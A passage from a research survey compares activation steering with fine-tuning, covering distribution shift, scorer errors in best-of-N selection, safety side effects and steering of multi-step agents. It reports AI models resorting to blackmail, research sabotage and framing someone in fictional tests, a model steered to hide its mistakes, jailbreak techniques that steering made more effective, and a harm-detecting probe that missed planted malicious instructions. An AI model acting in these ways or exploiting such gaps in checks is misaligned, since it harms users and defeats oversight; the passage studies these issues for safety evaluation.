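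### What would show a lasting change of goal

Inference-time steering does not change the weights, so it can give the deployed system a new goal only while the steering code is running or its effects remain in the context. The effects of fine-tuning last across conversations, but they may be a new habit, belief or style of answering rather than a new goal.

To show that steering or fine-tuning has given a model a new goal, an evaluator would have to show that the model keeps favouring a new outcome in kinds of situation that the developer didn't use to build the intervention. The model would also have to find other routes to that outcome when the usual one is blocked, and give up other things it favours to reach it. Any changes in its beliefs would have to be too small to explain the difference in its behaviour. For fine-tuning, the evaluator should also check that the new goal survives contrary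 prompts and unrelated further training.

None of the steering experiments described here meets that standard. The risk vector was tested in only one game, and the emotion experiments changed how often models did harmful things but did not establish what the models were trying to achieve.

Mazeika and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment comes closer in one respect, because it deliberately changed stored preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same choices as a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. But the training data were answers to questions about preferred outcomes, so this too was a way of controlling outputs. In open-ended questions, the model named its top-ranked outcome only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. The researchers did not test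 whether it would work towards the assembly's preferred outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that it would.

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to harmful answers on many subjects, is evidence that fine-tuning can change a broad disposition. But the harmful answers might not all serve the same outcome, so they don't show that the model has a goal either. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could steer one copy of a model and fine-tune another until both resorted to blackmail equally often, then test both on the altered scenarios in the table. If fine-tuning changes what a model pursues more than steering does, the fine-tuned copy should more often find a new way to reach the same outcome, particularly in tasks with many steps and tools, which offer more ways to reach it.

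## Testing on inputs unlike those used to build the intervention

An intervention needs testing on unfamiliar inputs even if it is not claimed to change the model's goals. A developer who wants a more truthful model builds a vector or a fine-tune from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but users will ask about many things those examples don't cover. This difference in inputs is called distribution shift. An intervention that works well on the developer's examples may do little for users' questions, or make the answers worse.

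### Fixing the settings before the test

An evaluator can test a steered model in six steps:

1. Choose the layer, the strength and the decoding settings on one set of inputs, then leave them alone.
2. Score the model with and without steering on fresh inputs of the same kind.
3. Do the same on reworded prompts, on prompts that give the model a role, and on new subjects.
4. Do the same on abilities that the steering should not affect, including the refusal of harmful requests.
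5. Report the average change on each set, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, and the worst cases.
6. Fine-tune another copy until it matches the steered model on the original inputs, and put it through the same tests.

Steering looks better than it is when evaluators choose a new strength for each test, as they are often tempted to do. A deployed system can't do the same, because it has no answer key for working out which strength suits the next question.

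The unsteered scores matter because a new prompt can change the unsteered model too. If $S$ is the score with steering and $U$ the score without it, the share of the effect that survives is

$$\frac{S_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}} - U_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose steering raises the share of true answers from 60% to 80%, but the steered model scores only 70% on reworded questions. If the unsteered model scores 50% on those questions, steering still adds 20 points. If the unsteered model scores 60%, steering adds only 10.

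Another problem is that an average gain can hide losses on some questions. A vector might raise the probability of the right answer by 30 points on six questions out of ten and lower it by 10 points on the other four. The average gain is 14 points, but steering has made the model worse on 40% of the questions.

### What selection can find

Decoding-time steering does not change the network's own scores, so its success on a new kind of question depends on how often the network already produces good answers and whether the scorer rates those answers above bad ones.

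Best-of-N selection shows the first dependence most clearly. If a share $p$ of the model's answers are good and the scorer never makes a mistake, the chance of returning a good answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 64 samples, the system finds a good answer 96% of the time on questions where 5% of the model's answers are good, but only 6% of the time on questions where 0.1% are. Reaching 96% on the harder questions would take about 3,300 samples. A developer who tested only on the easier questions could easily conclude that selection had solved the problem.

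Real scorers do make mistakes, and extra samples give them more chances to do so. Suppose that 5% of answers are good, and that another 1% are bad answers which the scorer rates above every good one. The system then succeeds only if it draws at least one good answer and none of the overrated ones:

$$0.99^N - 0.94^N$$

| Number of samples | Chance of returning a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
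| 16 | 48% |
| 32 | 59% |
| 64 | 51% |
| 256 | 8% |

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports this pattern in practice. Llama 3.1 8B answered difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and a separate reward model was used to choose among its sampled answers. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's ratings of the chosen answers kept rising.

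They also tested harmful requests followed by the start of a compliant answer. Best-of-64 cut the share of harmful answers from 54% to 34% in the 8B model, but only from 68% to 66% in a 3B model. The 3B model also had a weaker scorer, so we can't tell whether the model's size or the scorer explains the smaller drop.

Lin and Zhang's own method is meant to reach answers that the language model would rarely begin by itself. Where the model is uncertain about the next token, the method inserts a token chosen using the reward model's gradient, which estimates how each possible token would change the rating. The language model then continues from there. Harmful answers fell to 26% in the 8B model and 59% in the 3B model. When the researchers removed the gradient and let the 8B model propose the tokens itself, the rate rose to 38%. Decoding-time steering can therefore do more than pick from the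 model's usual answers, but the new information comes from the reward model.

### Vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

Steering vectors can be unreliable even before the inputs change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built average-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including a preference for immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. Each vector came from 250 questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. Braun then measured how far the vector moved the model towards the first answer on 500 new questions from the same set:

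$$\Delta m = \left(\text{logit}_{y^+} - \text{logit}_{y^-}\right)_{\text{steered}} - \left(\text{logit}_{y^+} - \text{logit}_{y^-}\right)_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other one. The average of $\Delta m$ over all the behaviours was positive, but for about a third of the questions $\Delta m$ was negative, meaning that steering made $y^+$ less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

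A small negative $\Delta m$ may leave the same option ahead, so the answer does not change. The figures therefore overstate how often users would notice a problem. They are still evidence against the idea that a vector strengthens or weakens one general disposition, since $\Delta m$ should then have the same sign on nearly every question.

Braun found a warning sign in the data used to build the vectors. Each pair of answers gives its own difference $\Delta_k$ between hidden states, and the vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Where the differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, so the vector is much shorter than a typical difference. The ratio

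$$M = \frac{\text{average length of } \Delta_k}{\text{length of } s}$$

is 1 when all the differences point the same way, and larger otherwise. It was around 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the vector would be $1/M$, or about 0.5 and 0.25 in these two cases. A developer can calculate $M$ before steering anything.

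Changing the kind of training prompt did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors were as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt was clearly the most effective, and steering still shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

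Braun tested the vectors only on questions similar to those used to build them. For other inputs, Braun cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. The vectors had smaller effects on these prompts, and they carried over best when the model already tended to show the behaviour without steering.

### One strength, many prompts

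Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark that assumes a developer sets the steering strength once. They used multiple-choice questions to test four ways of making vectors on six models and eight behaviours. They chose a strength on separate data, then kept it for prompts that gave the model a role, used a different framing, or were encoded in Base64, which writes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for average-difference vectors.

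| Questions about | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with a role | Steered, reframed | Steered, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination | Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
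| Refusal | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Roles and new framings sometimes weakened the behaviour and sometimes strengthened it. Base64 brought every model close to 0.5, which is what guessing between two options would give.

The Base64 result is weaker evidence about steering than it seems. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, the vector had raised the probability by 0.12, but encoding the question in Base64 lowered it by 0.26. Losing the vector's entire effect would explain less than half of that drop. The model probably couldn't read the encoded question, with or without steering.

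The benchmark's measure of robustness has the same weakness, because it divides the steered score on changed prompts by the steered score on ordinary ones. Here the result is 0.51 / 0.77, or 0.66, which counts as a failure. A vector with no effect could score a perfect 1 if the new prompt didn't change the model's answers. The main results do not include unsteered scores on the changed prompts, so we can't tell whether the vector stopped working or the prompts were harder for the model. Apparent improvements are ambiguous for the same reason, and the 13B model's rise from 0.75 to 0.86 may come entirely from the role.

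Ding and colleagues also set pass marks for control on ordinary prompts, for general ability and for robustness. On the refusal questions they compared eight combinations of model and method. None passed all three, and only one passed on robustness. Whether a combination passes depends on where the researchers set the pass marks and, for robustness, on the ratio as well. The individual scores are better evidence, and they show that a strength chosen on one set of prompts doesn't produce a predictable level of behaviour on another.

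### Side effects on safety

A vector can also affect behaviour that its developer wasn't trying to change. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits and attitudes not explicitly tied to refusal. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, both unaltered and with two simple, well-known techniques for getting round safety training.

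Steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points when the requests were plain. When attack techniques were added to the requests, some steering vectors raised that share by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Testing the steering and the attacks separately would have missed most of the risk. Averaging the results across vectors would also have hidden it, because the increases and decreases partly cancel.

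How a vector would affect harmful answers was hard to guess from the name of its trait but easier to predict from its overlap with the model's refusal direction. Vectors that pointed partly against that direction made harmful answers more common, and those that pointed partly along it made them less common. For one of the two techniques, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the five larger models but almost none in the 3B model.

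To test whether the overlap caused the effect, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. In the five larger models, the corrected vectors still had, on average, about 75% to 85% of the originals' effect on the rate of harmful answers. The overlap therefore causes some of the damage, but much less than the strong correlation suggests. Vectors that overlap with this direction may also overlap with others that matter for refusal, and later layers may rebuild the removed component.

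The side effects extended to harmless requests, which the Qwen models declined more often with a vector aligned with refusal and less often with one that opposed it. These effects don't require the model to have a new aim, because a vector meant to change an opinion can weaken a safeguard if the two share part of a direction. The system is still less safe for users, and the developer would not discover this by testing the opinion alone.

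### Steering during training and at inference

Few studies put steering and fine-tuning through the same test. *AxBench*, a benchmark published in 2025, compared ways of getting two Gemma models to write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then existing methods that edit hidden states. The benchmark tested control over a topic, so its ranking does not show which method holds up best when the inputs change.

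Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, offer a comparison on unfamiliar subjects, although they had a different purpose. They wanted to help a model try more varied solutions while it learns from rewards. Their method works as follows:

1. The model attempts each maths problem eight times, and a program checks the final answers.
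2. The researchers average the hidden states over each solution and subtract those of a wrong solution from those of a right one to the same problem.
3. They sort these differences into three groups and average each group to get three vectors.
4. On later problems, they use each vector for two of the eight attempts and leave the other two unsteered.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights from all eight attempts, and the researchers keep refreshing the vectors.

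The finished model answers test questions without steering. Zeng and colleagues also tried adding a vector at inference, to separate its effect there from its effect during training. The table gives a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and reasoning, which differ from the training problems.

| Training | Maths | Maths, steered at inference | Other subjects | Other subjects, steered at inference |
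|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 18.7% | 18.9% | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.5% | 25.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with steered attempts | 30.3% | 30.9% | 41.3% | 41.4% |

Steering at inference had almost no effect, while reinforcement learning on maths nearly doubled accuracy in the other subjects. This result doesn't generalize to all steering, because these vectors were meant to make the model's attempts differ from one another, and there is little reason to expect that to raise average accuracy. When Sinii and colleagues trained vectors directly on the reward, the vectors produced most of the improvement in maths that full training did.

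The gain in other subjects should also be treated with some caution. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored 26% on GPQA-Diamond, one of the three benchmarks, which is about what guessing would give on its four-option science questions. Any improvement there probably came from giving answers in a usable form, and the same may be true of part of the gain on the other two.

The last row of the table shows that a temporary change to the hidden states can have a permanent effect if the model is trained while the change is active. The vectors led the model to solutions it would otherwise have tried less often, and training then made those solutions more likely without any vector. Replacing the vectors with random directions, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, gave an accuracy of 39.5% in the other subjects, and reversing the vectors gave 39.1%. About two-thirds of the improvement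 over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from making the attempts more varied, rather than from what the vectors represented. In an 8-billion-parameter model, steered attempts added about 2 points in maths and nothing in other subjects.

### When fine-tuning does not carry over

Fine-tuning can also fail on new inputs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and measured how often each one misbehaved, on average, across three fictional tests. In these tests, the model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

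| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also tends to give ethical reasons | 3% |
| Almost three times as much text of the same kind | 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The advice conversations totaled about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. They were also much less like the tests, because the model only advises a person who faces a dilemma, while in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and has to act.

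The models in the last two rows both have low test scores, but they behaved differently in separate automated audits, which cover many other situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while the model trained on advice did best in them. Someone who saw only the test scores would have rated the two models equally. The more narrowly trained model would have been more dangerous, because the test could no longer reveal its problems.

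Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The advice probably carried over because of its content. In the last stage of preparing the conversations, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour on the tests was 19% instead of 1%, so unfamiliar examples are not enough by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right works better than only showing the action, and that doing both works best.

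They also found that a small wording change can weaken trained behaviour. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model then relies less on its safety training and more on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave in stories. Roles had uneven effects on steered models in FaithSteer-BENCH, so evaluators should vary the model's name and role when testing either training or steering.

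Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted could similarly depend on the task.

Interventions can, however, generalise well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several safety benchmarks at once, which may have kept them from fitting the training to a single test. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so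 the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to look for.

How fine-tuning generalizes also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could show different values in new situations if the earlier documents had described different specifications. A developer who reuses a fine-tuning dataset on a new base model therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply, even if the two models behave alike on the training examples.

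## Testing in agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a command that edits a file, reads the result and chooses again. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, describe each turn as an update to the context $c$, which is everything the agent has read and written so far:

$$c_t = (c_{t-1}, a_t, o_t)$$

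At each step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ based on the earlier context, and the environment returns a result $o_t$ that depends on both the context and the action. Steering directly changes only how the agent picks $a_t$, but the action affects the result, and both become part of the context for every later step.

The effects of steering can persist after the steering code is removed and even after the conversation ends. Suppose steering makes a programming agent favour an outdated library, and the agent builds a project around it and leaves a note explaining the choice. If the developer then removes the steering and starts a new conversation, the unsteered model will read those files and probably keep using the library. Clearing the cache and the transcript does not remove this influence. An evaluator can measure how much the files contribute by starting two new unsteered conversations,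 one with the altered files and one with the files restored from a backup. Some actions taken under steering, such as sending a blackmail message, cannot be undone.

Decoding-time steering can have the same lasting effects. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) measures a model's readiness to use tools by the probability of the single token that opens every tool call. Changing only that token's logit may determine whether the agent deletes a file or just writes about deleting it.

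### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a safety check handles 99% of an agent's steps correctly. If the steps are independent, the chance that it handles all of 100 steps correctly is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

| Success on each step | No lapse in 10 steps | No lapse in 100 steps | No lapse in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
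| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real steps are seldom independent, and their failures may share a cause, for example. If the check misses everything in 1% of 100-step tasks and nothing in the others, it still succeeds on 99% of steps, but now 99% of the tasks contain no lapse.

A lapse can also make the next one more likely, because the transcript now contains a precedent. If each lapse raises the chance of another at the next step to 50%, the chance of a run with no lapses is still 37%, but the average number of lapses per run rises from 1 to 1.9. An agent that rewords a blocked command and tries again gives the check more chances to fail. Some harm comes from a combination of steps. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that creates an empty script and changes its permissions, both harmless, and later fills the script with harmful code.

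The general formula multiplies together each step's chance of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded. Tests on isolated prompts don't measure those chances, so evaluators have to run whole tasks.

### RealControlBench

The broadest such test of steering dates from October 2026. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, compared steering with prompting on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used five or six steering methods per model, including average-difference vectors, probe directions and shifts to selected attention heads. The benchmark has six kinds of test:

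- Format rules: the model must answer in lowercase, in one sentence, without commas, with a question at the end, or with a fixed closing sentence. The steered model doesn't see the rule.
- Tool decisions: given a request and a list of tools, the model must call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or decline because no tool fits. If asking or declining was right, a scripted message then supplies the missing detail or tool, and the model must make the call.
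- Multi-turn tasks: the model works through 600 conversations in which tools really run and each result affects what comes next.
- Maths: the researchers build vectors from 160 problems in MATH500 and test them on 280 others and on two outside competitions.
- Shorter reasoning: the model must use fewer words without losing accuracy.
- Safety judgements: the model reads part of a command-line agent's run and labels the next action safe or unsafe. It does not act itself.

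Each cell of the table gives the score with no intervention, with prompting and with steering. The steering score comes from whichever steering method did best on that test, so the comparison favours steering.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | 3.2% / 95.6% / 39.3% | 0.5% / 90.9% / 28.0% | 0.5% / 89.9% / 34.0% |
| First tool decision | 32.0% / 40.5% / 42.0% | 25.7% / 41.0% / 29.2% | 38.7% / 65.7% / 46.3% |
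| Follow-up | 13.0% / 24.5% / 18.3% | 2.0% / 20.8% / 4.0% | 20.5% / 45.3% / 26.5% |
| Multi-turn tasks | 8.3% / 9.5% / 10.5% | 3.0% / 4.7% / 7.0% | 0.5% / 1.0% / 1.2% |
| MATH500 | 81.4% / 79.3% / 84.3% | 48.6% / 52.1% / 51.8% | 50.4% / 47.9% / 51.1% |
| Safety judgements | 37.2% / 46.9% / 48.3% | 34.7% / 51.1% / 46.1% | 33.8% / 48.9% / 51.1% |

Steering scored highest on the multi-turn tasks, but only by a small margin. Qwen completed 50 conversations with no intervention, 57 with prompting and 63 with the best steering method. The gap of six in 600 between steering and prompting is well within chance, especially after choosing the best of five methods. Llama's rise from 18 to 42 is less likely to be due to chance. Even the best system failed in nearly nine out of ten conversations, and Gemma completed too few to distinguish the methods.

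Qwen made its best first decisions when steered along the direction in which the contrasting examples vary most. This method scored 42.0% on first decisions, compared with 40.5% for prompting, but 16.3% on follow-up, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Someone who tested only the first decision would have picked the method that did worse on follow-up. Part of the reversal may come from the scoring, because the follow-up test leaves out requests where the right first move was to call a tool. If steering mainly made Qwen call tools more readily, its score would rise on those requests and fall on the ones that needed a question first, but we can't tell from the averages whether that happened.

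Steering failed most clearly on format rules. No steering method ever got a model to end with the fixed sentence, though a prompt usually could. The safety scores are poor for every method, since random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

For maths, Cai and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength on MATH500, then used the same settings on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, two harder sets of competition problems. All five methods improved Qwen's score on MATH500, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but none improved it on AMC. On AIME, the best method raised Qwen's score from 10% to 27%. Three methods improved Llama's scores on both MATH500 and AMC, and one of them raised its AMC score from 25% to 35%. On AIME, two of the three lowered Llama's score from 6.7% to 3.3%, and the third raised it to 10%. Gemma solved no AIME problems with or without steering. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems,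 so Qwen's gain is five problems and each of Llama's changes is a single problem. These results give little reason to expect a gain on one set of problems to carry over to another, but they are too noisy to support a stronger conclusion.

This may be partly because the researchers built the maths vectors by contrasting correct solutions by GPT-5.1 with the model's own solutions, many of which were presumably correct too. The vectors may therefore capture GPT-5.1's writing style as much as good reasoning.

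Steering was also worse than prompting at shortening reasoning. A prompt cut Qwen's reasoning by 42% and lowered its accuracy from 81% to 77%, while no vector cut it by more than about 3%. In Llama, the strongest vector cut length by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Cai and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether training would have done better than either prompting or steering.

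### Strong steering and task success

A steering strength that works for one step of a task can make another step fail. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues studied this in robot control in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026). They used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces a robot arm's next movement as tokens. An existing steering method sets neurons linked to words such as "up" to a constant value. In one simulated task, this method raised the arm so high that a mug being placed in a microwave hit the top of the opening.

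The researchers replaced the constant with a strength $\alpha_t$ that depends on feedback. If $e_t$ is the gap between the target height or speed and the current one, then

$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The three terms respond to the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing, and the constants $K$ set their weights. A second version used reinforcement learning to train a small controller for each task, with rewards for both the desired movement and finishing the task. The table gives average success on four sets of simulated tasks.

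| Steering | Success when steering for height | Success when steering for speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| Constant value of 5 | 71% | 72% |
| Constant value of 10 | 71% | 58% |
| Constant value of 20 | 27% | 2% |
| Feedback | 71% | 73% |
| Trained controller | 74% | 76% |

The trade-off is unclear because strong steering often failed to produce the intended movement too. At a steering value of 20, the arm's average height fell in all four sets of tasks, while its average speed rose in two and fell in two. Feedback changed average speed by less than 4% in every set, so it preserved success largely by steering very little. The evidence is stronger in a separate test on pick-and-place tasks, where constant steering raised average speed from 17 to 25 centimetres per second and cut success from 40% to 15%, while the trained controller reached 21 centimetres per second with 49% success.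 The controller was trained on task rewards, which may account for some of that success regardless of speed.

Language agents have a similar problem with fixed vectors. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, tested small models on household chores described in text, online shopping, science experiments and moving around a grid. They built vectors from the difference between an agent's successful and failed attempts, or between the useful and useless steps of one failed attempt. For each new task, their system finds similar past tasks and builds a vector from them. The table shows average scores across the four environments.

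| Model | No help | One fixed vector | Vector made for the task | Written steps | Task vector and written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3 4B | 22.6 | 18.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.1 | 16.8 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.6 | 22.8 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

The fixed vector here is the usual average difference. A second kind of fixed vector scored within about 2 points of the model with no help. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average-difference vector raised the score on household chores from 40% to 47% but cut the shopping score from 46 to 21, so a developer who tested only chores would have kept it. The task vectors work better because they carry information about the current task, taken from records of earlier attempts. The model's weights contain neither this new information nor the written steps.

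Steering can also gradually degrade a long run. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to hide its mistakes from users, or to treat distressed users dismissively, and steered it toward the opposite behavior. The steering kept working through conversations of five and ten turns. But when the researchers added the same vector to every token, the model repeated more and more of its earlier sentences, and in the longer conversations its answers also became less coherent. Each repetition stays in the transcript and may prompt more.

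They had better results when they steered only the tokens that needed it. Let $\rho$ be a token's position along the honesty direction $\hat v$, $m$ the boundary between honest and dishonest examples, and $s$ a typical honest value. One of their methods applies

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

and leaves every other token alone. The model repeated itself less and, in most tests, kept more of its general ability.

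The same direction also worked in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players. Without steering, the other players won 49% of games. When the researchers steered only the impostors, the other players won 95% or 80%, depending on the method. The direction came from conversations about an assistant's own mistakes, so it carried over to a very different task with many more steps. These results don't show whether the impostors' aim changed, because an impostor that still favours winning but can no longer lie would lose just as often.

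### Steering only the steps that look harmful

Luo and colleagues' system, also from June, combines a detector with steering in agents that type commands into a computer. Before each action, a probe reads the hidden state at the end of the context. If the probe flags the step as harmful, the code adds a vector that changes 10 numbers in each token's hidden state at one layer. A separate language model compares the actions produced at different steering strengths and picks one, weighting safety at 60% and usefulness at 40%.

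| Model | Harmful steps carried out, before and after | Broken outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 17% | 2% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% → 4% | 4% → 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% → 14% | 0% → 14% |

On average, the rate of harmful actions fell from 86% to 13%, a much larger drop than a prompt reminding the agent to behave safely produced. But broken outputs, meaning endless repetition or text that stops mid-sentence, rose from 2% to 19%. Some of the improvement probably comes from the language model choosing among candidate actions, a form of best-of-N selection. The Gemma percentages are all multiples of 1/14, so they were probably measured on only 14 steps.

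Luo and colleagues measured these rates on the first harmful step of each task, isolated from the rest of the run. The rates would therefore not include an agent that refuses at that step but tries another way two steps later. The probe labelled 97% of steps correctly on average. At that rate, it would label 100 independent steps without an error only about 7% of the time, though some of its errors would be false alarms.

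The detector, a probe, was also the weak point on unfamiliar inputs. In a further test with Qwen, the user's request was harmless, but the agent's surroundings contained planted malicious instructions, which the probe did not reliably detect. When the researchers applied the steering themselves at the right step, the share of successful attacks fell from 87% to 7%, with no broken outputs. A deployed system would have nobody to choose that step, so its protection depends on the probe as much as on the steering vector.

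### Steering one agent with another

A developer can also correct an agent with messages and leave its computations alone. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a supervisor trained to do this for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent often wastes effort, for example by looking up the same film three more times after finding the actress it needed.

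After each step, the supervisor quickly judges, yes or no, whether stepping in could change the outcome. If yes, it reasons at more length and writes a message. The researchers trained the supervisor by replaying runs from the same intermediate point with and without a message and rewarding messages that led to better final answers. They did not change the searching agent's weights.

A trained supervisor that stepped in during the run raised the searching agent's average score on seven sets of questions from 42.7 to 49.4, sending fewer than one message per task. An untrained supervisor added only 1.8 points. Stepping in during the run also helped more than training the same supervisor to write a plan beforehand, which added about 3 points, or to check the finished answer, which added about 2. The trained supervisor also improved the scores of three agents it had never worked with by 6 to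 16 points.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the supervisor mainly learns to detect and correct drift, while the frozen agent still supplies the ability to do the task. The results with unfamiliar agents support this, but the supervisor may also contribute knowledge. It is a newer and stronger model than the original searching agent, and the gain rose to 17 points when it intervened as often as possible. At that rate, it may have done part of the task through its messages. Tests on questions that the supervisor can't answer from its own knowledge would help to separate the effect of correcting drift from the effect of added knowledge.

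### Steered and fine-tuned agents on the same task

Few studies directly compare a steered agent with a fine-tuned one. The closest is *ASA*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), which covers only the decision to call a tool. They worked with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that rarely called tools, even when its hidden states showed that it needed one. Their method uses a probe to check whether a request needs a tool, then adds a vector once, at the end of the prompt, if it does, or subtracts the vector if it doesn't. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the examples used to build the vectors.

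| Method | Needed calls made | Calls made when no tool was needed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11% | 15% |
| Steering with the probe | 35% | 5% |
| Steering without the probe | 36% | 50% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 58% | 46% |
| LoRA on compressed weights | 32% | 12% |

The LoRA model made more of the needed calls than the steered model did, but also many more needless ones. Without its probe, the steered model was just as poor at separating needed calls from needless ones, so the advantage comes from the probe, not the vector. A fairer test would put the same probe in front of the LoRA model. The second LoRA result is close to the steering result, which suggests that training settings also matter a good deal. These results don't show what happens after the first call.

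*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting and fine-tuning on agents that handle everyday requests over several turns, recording 23 habits, such as when an agent asks questions or searches the web. Prompting Gemma 4 12B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each habit raised that behaviour from 3% to 22% on average, but the effect varied widely. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose by 93 percentage points, while the instruction about handling missing information had no effect. Fine-tuning Gemma on runs by Claude Opus 5 hardly moved its habits towards Claude's. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, its similarity to Claude went from 0.604 to 0.601 with one training method and to 0.607 with another, while its similarity to the original Gemma stayed above 0.9. Each prompt targeted one habit, while training targeted all of them together, so the results don't show which method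 works better, but they do show that changing the weights can leave most of an agent's habits in place.

Matched comparisons already exist for single prompts. For *Steer2Edit* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on the same examples that supplied the steering vectors, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with LoRA on 11 tasks. The missing experiment would extend this design to whole runs:

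1. Choose an open model that can finish at least half of the tasks unaided, so that there is room to see both gains and losses.
2. Use one set of examples to build a vector and to fine-tune a copy. Keep the examples unlike the test tasks, since Claude models trained on scenarios close to a test did well on it without improving in wider audits.
3. Adjust both until they show the target behaviour equally often on single requests, such as asking before deleting a file.
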